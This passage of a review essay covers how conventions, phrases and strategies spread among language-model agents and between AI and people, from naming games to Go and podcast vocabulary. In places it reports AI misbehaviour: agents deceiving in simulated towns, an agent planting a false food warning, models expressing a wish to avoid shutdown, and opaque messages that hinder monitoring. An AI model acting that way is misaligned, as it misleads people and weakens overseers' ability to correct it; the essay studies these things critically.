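The threshold was also higher when a group had settled on the letter its model favoured than when it had settled on the other. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it even without any committed agents. This is further evidence that the models were not copying a fixed outcome from their training data, because a model that had only learned that such games end in agreement would have kept the letter it had.

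### How group size changes a bias

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello et al., 2025), by the same three researchers and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, extended this work to much larger groups. It later appeared in *PNAS*. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five games can have 1,365 different memories, including the empty one. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory. They could then simulate thousands of agents by looking up these probabilities instead of running the model each time.

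They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them related to social groups. In groups of 24, interaction affected the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o agents somewhat preferred "Mexican" to "American" at the start, and their groups settled on "Mexican" even more often.
- It created others. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
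- It reversed others. Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that favoured "gay".

When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although all four models had nearly the same initial preference. The words were only labels in a matching game, so these results do not show that a group would treat one kind of person worse than another.

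Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent as group size increased. The size at which one word always won varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", but with "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in groups of around 10,000 Qwen agents.

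As with drift, chance has a larger effect in small groups. If each agent picks one of two words at random, the standard deviation of the share that picks the first word is about 10 percentage points for 24 agents and half a point for 10,000. Suppose agents' responses to their memories also shift the share by one point per round in favour of a particular word. Early chance variation can easily outweigh that shift in the small group but not in the large one, so the large group settles on the favoured word almost every time.

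Group size can also change the direction of a bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight", and only groups of six or more reversed that preference. Testing one agent or a group of five would not have revealed the reversal.

A few large groups never agreed at all. Large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" kept using both words.

### Agreement without a reward

Agents may conform even when they gain nothing by it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no reward and no memory of earlier rounds.

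Agents running on most of the ten models tended to adopt the more popular option. The responses of all ten fitted the same curve, which physicists also use to describe magnets. Let *m* be the share of agents with option A minus the share with option B. If an agent has no preference of its own, the chance that it chooses A is

*P*(A) = (1 + tanh(*βm*))/2.

The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, differs between models. Suppose 60 per cent of agents have A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, the chance of choosing A is almost exactly 60 per cent, as in neutral copying. If *β* is 2, the chance is 69 per cent and the majority tends to grow. If *β* is 0.5, the chance is 55 per cent and the majority tends to shrink.

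The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. Newer models may not have the same limits. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own preferences tended to matter less.

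### Phrases that spread in simulated towns

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the options and asked the agents to choose. Agents in open-ended settings have to decide for themselves whether something needs a name.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. The town has more than 40 locations, New York's current weather and access to real news. Agents have jobs, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools. Some tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Agents also keep a lasting record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships, so a phrase can remain available to them for days.

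In the first season, five towns ran in parallel for 15 days. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mix of models. All started with the same roles and rules, but the results ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population.

Akkil and colleagues also concluded that the same models behaved differently in the mixed town. Claude agents stayed honest when they lived only with each other but not when they lived with other models, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, which describes this as a kind of peer pressure.

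This is plausible, since other experiments show agents following a majority. But each town ran only once. Agents' choices are partly random and early differences can grow, so two towns with identical populations might also have turned out differently. Running each town several times would show whether mixed and unmixed towns differ more than repeat runs of the same town do.

The second season followed eight small populations, and this time the agents' language drew the most attention. In one town, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, they said "the ledger remembers" to warn that others could hold someone's past conduct against them. Baronchelli notes that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent introduced a phrase, others adopted it, and they soon used it without explanation. Some phrases became templates for new ones.

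Agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). In a town of about ten agents over 16 days, that would be roughly 30 times per agent per day. This count does not show how widely the phrase spread, because an agent that rereads its own diary can keep repeating itself. The number of agents that used the phrase after first seeing it elsewhere would be a better measure of its spread.

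The study shows that phrases can take on local meanings and spread. Because each town ran only once, it does not show how often this happens or whether "the ledger remembers" would appear in a second run.

### Which new names catch on

Price and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*. They followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared.

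This is very different from the naming game, where almost every group agrees on a name. The game rewards agents for matching and gives them nothing else to talk about. In a town, many coined names probably refer to things that no other agent needs to mention.

Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest among agents close to the one that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names were also more likely to be adopted. These associations do not establish that exposure or brevity caused adoption. For instance, a useful tool may come up in many messages and also give agents a reason to use its name.

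Names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which several agents might need to discuss at once. Agents in one town also coined many new names in a short time when they tried to write outside their simulation. This fits the idea that shared names appear when agents have something to coordinate. Agents on the message board in the OpenAI incident likewise developed terms such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing shared work.

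In follow-up experiments, agents introduced labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels. A bias built into the model should produce similar labels in every population, so the differences are good evidence that the agents' interactions determined which labels each population adopted.

Coining names and adopting them may be separate tendencies. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, put agents in groups of four and checked whether at least two of them later reported the same name for something. Groups of four different models reached a shared name in 97 per cent of sessions, while groups of open-weight models did so in 0 to 60 per cent. In the mixed groups, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 shared names, though the proposer had spoken first in only eight sessions. A few models could therefore supply most of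 the vocabulary in a mixed population.

### Codes developed under time pressure

Some groups go beyond naming things and compress whole messages. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues built a platform for studying this in controlled experiments (*GlossoGen*, 2026). In their main scenario, described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent can observe the alien's colours and sounds but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. Another is a doctor who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The alien gets worse the longer they take to communicate.

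Over repeated emergencies, the agents' messages moved away from English until people could not understand them. The codes were compositional, which means that the meaning of a message depended on the meanings of its parts, and the agents could form new words from existing pieces. For example, if "ka" stood for red and "lo" for humming, an agent could describe a red, humming alien as "kalo" without first agreeing on a word for that combination.

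The researchers identified three conditions that were essential for such a language to develop:

- The agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently.
- They ran on strong models.
- They had a "postmortem" stage in which they could agree on conventions.

The first and third conditions make sense because a code takes effort to set up. Suppose two agents need 60 words to agree on a code that then saves 12 words per emergency. They break even after five emergencies. If there is only one, plain English takes fewer words. Without a postmortem, the agents would presumably have to explain the code during an emergency, which would delay the patient's care.

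Learning an existing code was easier than developing one. New agents picked up a code just from seeing it in use, and weaker models could learn codes they could not have created.

### The "secret language" headlines

News outlets reported the second season of Emergence World as something more sinister. El País ran the headline *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), and Euronews ran a similar one, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). These headlines were based on a real finding that, in some towns, people could not make sense of up to half of the messages. Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London who read transcripts for the Guardian, called them "very much Finnegans Wake and Flann O'Brien".

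But the study did not show that agents made their messages obscure to hide them from people. Baronchelli describes compressed messages, shared metaphors and technical jargon with no clear referent. A newcomer to a hospital ward or a trading floor would find much the same. El País also reported episodes of deliberate deception, but an agent can deceive in plain English, so this does not explain the strange wording. In the Veyru experiments, where the codes really were unreadable, the agents had an obvious reason to be brief.

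Part of the obscurity may come from training. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) suggests that models used to have a reason to write clearly, because human raters had to understand an answer to approve it. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, where a solution earns its reward whether or not a person can follow the text. The paper speculates that models may therefore drift towards a dense style that helps them solve problems but is hard for people to read. If so, the agents already had some of the odd language habits seen in the towns before they met.

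Researchers would need different evidence to show that agents were deliberately hiding what they meant. They could tell some groups that people were reading their messages, then check whether those messages became harder to understand than messages from other groups with the same task and the same need for brevity. Unreadable messages make agents harder to monitor whatever the cause, but shorthand and concealment probably need different remedies.

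## How people and AI systems select and copy each other's work

On the German wikis, the feed influenced which pages agents found and so which labels they copied. People who use search engines and social platforms also choose mostly from what software shows them. People also select among machines, as raters who compare a model's answers during training and as customers who choose which model to use. Ranking, rating and buying all depend on some kind of score, which may not match what people value.

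### Ranking decides what people see

A recommender system predicts which items a user will respond to and shows those first. Brinkmann and colleagues describe two common methods. Content filtering recommends items similar to ones the user chose before, so a person who has bought running shoes sees other running gear. Collaborative filtering recommends items chosen by users with similar histories, and it can cross from one kind of product to another. If two people like the same films and albums, the system may show one of them a book the other enjoyed. Both methods change how many people get the chance to copy a cultural trait, though neither creates one.

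Many platforms earn money from users' attention, so their systems score items by engagement, such as clicks, viewing time or purchases. The systems keep showing people the items with high scores. The rest remain available, but few people see them.

Suppose a platform shows two posts to 1,000 people each. An angry rumour gets 120 clicks, and 30 of those readers are later glad they read it. A clear explanation of the same event gets 60 clicks, and 50 of those readers are later glad. A system that ranks posts by clicks puts the rumour first, although more people were glad they read the explanation. Emotional and moral content tends to attract attention. So does content about threats, which people also favour when they retell stories. Writers produce more of what they expect to be widely distributed, so the ranking also influences which posts get written.

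Recommenders can amplify popularity too. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that the "who to follow" feature on X, formerly Twitter, disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular. This resembles conformity, but the extra advantage comes from the software and doesn't require users to prefer popular accounts. The finding concerns links between users, so it does not show which opinions or styles spread. Platforms could also score items in other ways, such as by how well they appeal to people who usually disagree.

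### Ratings decide how models behave

When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, raters choose between answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the traits of the preferred answers. Raters may reward traits that the developers never meant to teach. Brinkmann and colleagues mention chatbots that became more likely to endorse strong political views or to express a desire to avoid shutdown.

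Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for such an effect in vocabulary. They had two versions of Meta's model Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of nearly 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020. Only one version had been trained on human preferences. That version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the other used it less than once per million. The exact ratio means little, because the other version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The comparison across all words is more informative. The preference-trained version used 814 words significantly more than the other version did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves.

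Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They had Llama write many abstracts from the same keywords and picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract that had many of the words and one that had few. They left out abstracts with well-known examples such as "delve", which raters might recognise. Most participants lived in African countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. In 4,039 ratings, people preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time.

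Training can enlarge this slight preference. Llama 3's developers used direct preference optimisation. In the idealised mathematics of this method, if raters prefer text A to text B with odds *r*, training multiplies the model's odds of writing A rather than B by *r* to the power of *k*. The number *k* is larger the further developers let the model move from its starting point. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 are about 1.10 to 1, so the model's odds of writing A rather than B rise by a factor of 2.6 if *k* is 10, a common setting, and by a factor of about 18 if *k* is 30.

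The experiment supports one cause of overuse but doesn't rule out others. The two versions of Llama differed in other parts of their training, though Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that those parts lead to overused words. They also discarded almost half of the ratings, mostly because participants failed attention checks.

Raters and readers may have different tastes, so a word that sounds careful to a rater may sound false to a scientist. Raters may also reward style over content. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) cites work by Wu and Aji in which people tended to prefer polished answers with less substance to plainer ones with more.

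### Buyers and users decide which models survive

Customers weigh price, convenience, usefulness and legal requirements when they choose an AI model, and companies keep running the models that enough people use or pay for. Brinkmann and colleagues write that in 2023 Meta's LLaMA attracted attention because it was small and therefore cheap to run, and that ChatGPT did better than many comparable models because it was easier to use and more helpful.

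The paper conjectures that the market will favour appealing products, some of which serve people's welfare better than others. This is plausible, partly because a user can tell at once whether an answer is quick, cheap and pleasant to read, but may never discover that it was wrong. The paper does not measure this effect.

Buying is also a coarse form of selection, because a customer gets the whole model, including all its habits. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that for about 18 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, millions of people used one dominant model, GPT-3.5, which had a distinctive vocabulary. Presumably few of them chose it for that vocabulary. Its characteristic words reached a huge audience because the product was popular, much as a gene can spread because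 it sits next to a useful one.

### What Go players learned from machines

The best long record of people adopting machine discoveries comes from Go, where AlphaGo had found strong moves by playing against itself. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They judged each move with KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after its own best move. If these were 52 and 55 per cent, the quality of the human move was 100 − 3 = 97.

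The average quality of human players' Go moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017.

Professionals also began to play novel moves earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the database. This move should come later as the database grows, and before 2016 it tended to, but afterwards it suddenly came earlier. The novel moves also improved. Before the arrival of superhuman programs, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

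Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so memorised openings were of little use, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
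- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would run out. Those replies had improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If people had copied their novel moves from such games, many would no longer have counted as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

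These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. They are weaker evidence that people invented the new moves unaided. Professionals could study far more AI games than the researchers simulated, and could apply a pattern learned from a program in a position the program never reached. No group of professionals went without AI, so the evidence that AI caused the change is mainly its timing, which is striking after such a long flat period.

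Players also began to play more like the machines. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, describe a replay of 300 years of human games, in which human moves matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often from 2017 onwards. How people study a program may matter too. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a 2020 analysis of Go, concludes that observing an AI's reasoning processes seems to improve human decisions.

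### Why a machine's solution can disappear

Brinkmann and colleagues used transmission chains to test whether a machine's solution would last among ordinary people, rather than Go professionals with years to study and strong reasons to win. Each of the 177 participants saw networks of six points joined by arrows and chose an eight-move path through each. Every move gained 140 or 20 points or lost 20 or 100. Before choosing, the participant watched the previous player's path through the same network.

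People tend to stop considering a path once it includes a large loss, even if a bigger gain follows. The researchers therefore built an algorithm with the opposite tendency and put it in second position in half of the chains. They adjusted it to score about as well as a person overall and did not tell participants whether they were watching a person or a machine.

In networks where avoiding losses was a poor strategy, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than a comparable person in an all-human chain. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and later players had no advantage. If each player kept the same fraction of the previous player's gain, less than half a point would have remained by the eighth player.

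At equal scores, participants copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm's paths than from human ones. They did not know which paths came from the algorithm, so the bias was against the content of the paths rather than their source. They also copied human paths less when those paths contained more large losses. Each new player brought the path a little closer to what people usually do.

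### When a machine's solution lasts

For a follow-up, the group changed the design so that learners could choose whom to copy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, they did this because people in a 2022 experiment had preserved complex strategies when they could learn from successful individuals.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports an experiment with 1,155 people. Each population had five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and another 15 populations were entirely human. Each player made ten moves through a network. A cautious player could earn 200 points on every move, for a total of 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each of the remaining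 seven moves earned 400, for a total of 2,650.

The machines practised on 1,000 networks in five minutes and found this strategy. People practised on six networks in the same time, and none of the 195 people in the first generation found it. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations ever found it on their own, and four others learned it from that person.

From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and picked one to learn from. About 87 per cent picked the highest scorer, so 90 per cent of those who could learn directly from a machine did so. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation learned the machine's strategy. In the other six, the strategy lasted for at least one generation and then died out. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations was linked to a machine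 through a line of teachers and learners.

People copied the strategy and also understood it. They used it on networks they had never seen, and in each generation about 30 to 50 per cent of them wrote that one should accept losses early. People who could learn directly from the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in all-human populations, but this advantage shrank to about 229 points by the last generation.

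Choosing whom to copy may not explain the different results of the two experiments, because other things changed too. In the second, the machines were much better than people, one strategy worked on almost every network, and learners practised it four times before teaching it. The group's simulations do support a role for choice, since the better strategy failed to persist when agents could not easily tell who was successful. Early trials also showed that a machine's strategy spreads only under narrow conditions, because people found simple strategies without a machine's help and could not learn or pass on those that needed a long and exact sequence of moves.

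### Chatbot words in human speech

People in these experiments wanted to learn a better strategy, but people may also copy machines without meaning to. One way to detect this is to track how often they use unusual words such as "delve". A rise in unscripted speech is better evidence than a rise in writing, because a chatbot may have written the text, while speakers must be choosing the word themselves.

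Yakura and colleagues had GPT models edit human texts and measured which words the models added most often. They then counted those words in 824,634 podcast episodes from 2017 to 2026. A classifier selected episodes with spontaneous conversation and agreed with human judges in about 90 per cent of cases.

For comparison, they estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT. For "delve", they used a blend of other words that the models neither favoured nor avoided, and whose combined frequency had closely matched that of "delve" before November 2022. The blend's frequency after that date served as the estimate. If the estimate was 100 episodes containing "delve" in a given month, and the actual number was 144, the increase was 44 per cent.

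The word "delve" became more common in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Its use also rose by about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, although the education result could have been chance, and did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the AI models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly became rarer.

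Anderson and colleagues used a smaller sample of 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts and compared the suspect words with synonyms, such as "explore" for "delve". On average, the suspect words became about 23 per cent more common and the synonyms about 3 per cent. But of the 20 suspect words they found, only five rose significantly. "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly, and the rise in "delve" could have been due to chance. "Align" rose, but possibly because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values.

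The two comparison groups have different weaknesses. Synonyms help to rule out a change of topic, but if speakers replace "explore" with "delve", "explore" becomes rarer and the gap between the two looks too large. Yakura and colleagues excluded close synonyms for this reason, so their blend of comparison words matches a word's earlier trend but not its subject. Both methods point the same way, which is reassuring.

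*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), a larger study of writing, compares news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. AI-favoured words became more common in 26 languages and rarer in eight, with an average rise of 15 per cent, while similar words that AI does not favour fell by 4.5 per cent. This is less direct evidence of what people do themselves, because journalists may have picked up the words or chatbots may have written some of the articles.

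### Did chatbots cause the change?

Anderson and colleagues leave the question open because many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022, and the models may have learned a human trend and then amplified it. They say researchers would have to follow the same speakers for years and record how much AI-written language each encountered to settle the question.

Yakura and colleagues do claim a causal link, and they answer part of this objection in the latest version of their paper. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable change. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot randomly used one of two names for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's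 word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The experiment assigned the words at random, so it shows that a short chat can change what people say a few minutes later, but not how long the change lasts. The podcasts show a lasting change across many speakers, but not which of them used a chatbot. Together, the experiment and the podcasts make ChatGPT the most likely cause of the change for the group of words as a whole, though not necessarily for any one word. Some speakers may have picked the words up from AI-written articles or from other people.

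Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing and may have avoided it. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-3.5 on ChatGPT's free tier, and its newer models used the word less. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from the podcasts how much each contributed to the fall. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common.

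If people now speak partly like chatbots, fresh human text may also do less to prevent model collapse, as Yakura and colleagues point out.

### A machine's proof in human hands

Mathematicians copy more deliberately, and they often rebuild what they copy. A case from October 2026 began with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Checking every set of three takes about *n*³ steps. A faster method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches from both ends for two others that cancel it out, which takes about *n*² steps in total. Researchers had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent 2 for 3SUM, or the exponent 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network.

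*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first change would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even with no extra overhead. The result's importance is theoretical, because researchers had used the assumptions to argue that many other problems, such as fitting one polygon inside another, cannot be solved much faster. They now have to reconsider how strong those arguments are.

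An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that the two authors had then simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) continued the revision within the same month, building on their paper. Unlike the spread of "delve", this uptake involved people examining the machine's work, changing it and passing on a version that others could learn from more easily. The result also met the conditions from the experiments on networks, since people had not found it themselves, could check that it was better and could teach it.

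Some mathematicians object to the race for such results. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Harris (2026) had similarly argued in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

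Their objection resembles the complaint about clicks. Solved problems were long a good measure of understanding, because a person who solved a hard problem usually had to understand something new and could explain it to others. A model can produce a valid proof before anyone has learned from it. The 3SUM proof shows that people can come to understand such a proof later, but only after specialists have worked through it. After a release as large as OpenAI's that October, far fewer people can rework each proof than can count the problem as solved.

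## Whether practices build up across generations of agents

Cumulative culture is culture in which later generations improve on inherited traits, beyond what one individual could achieve alone. The 3SUM proof improved as successive researchers revised it, and much of human technology developed in a similar way. Copying alone does not make culture cumulative, since agents could pass on a label like "R4" for years without improving anything.

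### Four requirements

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the definitions that researchers use and concluded that a population must meet four requirements:

1. Individuals change a behaviour or something they make, whether by invention or by accident.
2. Others acquire the change through social learning.
3. The change improves performance, for example by making a route shorter or a blade sharper.
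4. The cycle repeats, so that performance improves in successive steps.

Traits can persist for a long time without meeting all four. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters introduced, but no meerkat has improved on the practice. People copy and change first names without making them work any better. Growing complexity is not enough either, since an application form that gains a page every year usually becomes less useful.

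*Cumulative culture in nonhumans* describes a stricter test by Dean and colleagues, in which a trait must become more complex and go beyond what a single individual could have invented. Mesoudi and Thornton treat going beyond individual invention as a likely result of further features that are typical of human culture. For example, people build new skills on old ones, as with calculus and arithmetic, and combine separate lines of invention. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* makes a related distinction between improving traits that exploit known phenomena, as with better sails, and exploiting new phenomena, as with the steam engine.

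It is hard to establish what an individual could invent alone, because people enter an experiment already knowing a great deal that they learned from others, and language models start with even more. Researchers can instead compare agents that inherit something with agents that work alone for the same time or at the same cost.

An experiment with homing pigeons shows why control groups matter when testing whether practices build up across generations. Sasaki and Biro let one pigeon learn a route home over 12 flights, then had it fly 12 more with an inexperienced partner. They then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this over five generations. The birds in these chains ended up with shorter routes than lone birds or unchanging pairs that had flown the same journey repeatedly. Without those control groups, the improvement could have come from practice alone.

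### Advice in a giving game

The early experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) also had an easily measured outcome, the resources that agents accumulated. In each round of their donor game, an agent could give up some of its resources, and the recipient gained twice that amount. All agents gain if they all give, but an agent keeps more in any single round by giving nothing. Agents could see how their partners had recently behaved towards others. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. These written strategies were the inherited traits.

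The results depended heavily on the model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably became cooperative, Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved only slightly, and GPT-4o populations ended up giving little or nothing. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, Claude populations did even better, but the other two did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model, which suggests that chance events early in a run had lasting effects.

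The Claude populations seem to meet all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's requirements in a simple form. They would probably fail the stricter test, because a single agent could easily think of being generous to generous partners. The hard part is getting a whole population to do it. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### Artefacts that outlive their makers

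In the donor game, the researchers decided who would advise the next generation and when. *TerraLingua* leaves this to the agents. Twenty of them start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells where food is scarce. An agent can spend energy to create offspring, and it dies after 100 steps, or sooner if it runs out of energy. It remembers only a short note from the previous step. But it can leave artefacts, such as a list of food locations or a set of rules, which other agents can read, edit or destroy long after it has died.

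Agents built on earlier artefacts. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and later to a detailed plan that drew on other agents' food maps. The researchers used a Claude model to trace which artefacts influenced which. In the standard version of the world, the longest line of descent averaged 175 artefacts.

Populations in that version lasted 1,671 steps on average, so the longest line gained a new artefact about every ten steps. An agent could live for 100 steps, so the line does not represent 175 generations. Many of its links probably connect texts by the same agent, or by agents that were alive at the same time.

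For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write artefacts but not perceive them afterwards. They also varied the agents' instructions and food supply. The table shows averages over five runs of each version. The complexity score combines measures of vocabulary, grammar and how hard the text is to predict or compress.

| Version of the world | Complexity of artefacts | Artefacts per agent | Steps the population lasted |
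|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 | 5.3 | 1,671 |
| Artefacts unreadable | 0.60 | 3.3 | 2,251 |
| Agents told to be creative | 0.73 | 9.6 | 108 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 0.63 | 3.7 | 419 |

*TerraLingua* interprets the long lines of descent and the more complex artefacts as signs of cumulative culture. They are good evidence of change and social transmission, but not of improvement. Lines of descent are bound to be shorter when agents can't read earlier artefacts. Populations also lasted longer without readable artefacts, which the paper suggests may be because the agents had less to process. The agents told to be creative wrote the most complex artefacts but died out soonest because they neglected to find food and reproduce.

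Artefacts may also help agents in ways besides survival. Agents that could read them shared more and were less aggressive than those that couldn't, and in one case agents found their way and gathered food using path markers that another agent had left. But inherited texts can also do harm. To keep others out of its way, one agent wrote a false warning that food was sparse in the south. To test whether the artefacts helped overall, researchers could check whether each generation found food faster than the last, and whether this happened only when agents could read what earlier ones had left.

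### Stories in a decaying store

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), three agents could send one another messages and write to a shared text store. Each agent began every cycle with no memory of earlier ones, so a cycle was in effect a generation. Their only instructions were to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work. The software gradually garbled stored text and deleted it after about 16 cycles, so content could last longer only if agents kept rewriting it.

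In ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents divided up roles, agreed on procedures and invented worlds and myths. Jones and Hauert tracked invented names and phrases, such as "Fractal Garden", to see whether agents still used them after the original text was gone. They found that some themes lasted well beyond 16 cycles.

The agents also developed different ways of managing the store. In some runs they kept adding to a few large entries and rereading them, so 38 to 52 per cent of the stored text they read was garbled. In others they wrote a new set of notes each cycle for agents in the next cycle to read, and only 5 to 18 per cent was garbled.

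Jones and Hauert use the anthropologist Dan Sperber's definition of culture, in which people continually reconstruct what they pass on. Themes that outlast the stored text are good evidence of culture in this sense, but not of cumulative culture, because themes can persist without improving. The closest thing to a performance measure is the share of garbled text in the store, which rose quickly, levelled off and then fell slightly. The fall might mean that the agents were getting better at maintaining the store. But it was small, and every run used the same kind of store, so there is no comparison group without inherited text.

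It is also unclear what would count as improvement in a myth. Mesoudi and Thornton allow aesthetic appeal as a measure of performance, and *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* examines whether changes in human art can meet their requirement. To test Jones and Hauert's stories for improvement, readers could rate early and late ones without knowing which were which.

### Sharing a world or working alone

SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler introduced in August 2026, directly tests whether artefacts work. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes how hundreds of initially identical agents build artefacts from materials in a simulated world and write programs to control them. The researchers then remove the agents, and a simulator tests the artefacts under disturbances the agents had not encountered. Unlike a measure of a text's complexity, the result depends on what an artefact does.

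The agents left one another both working artefacts and programs that others could read and run. Most reuse began with an agent observing an artefact in the world rather than hearing about it from another agent. For comparison, the researchers had agents search in isolation and took the best result.

In *SwarmWorld*, agents in shared worlds produced a broader and more resilient set of technologies than isolated agents, but isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best artefact. The researchers called this a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes's 2026 commentary). Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a collection of technologies.

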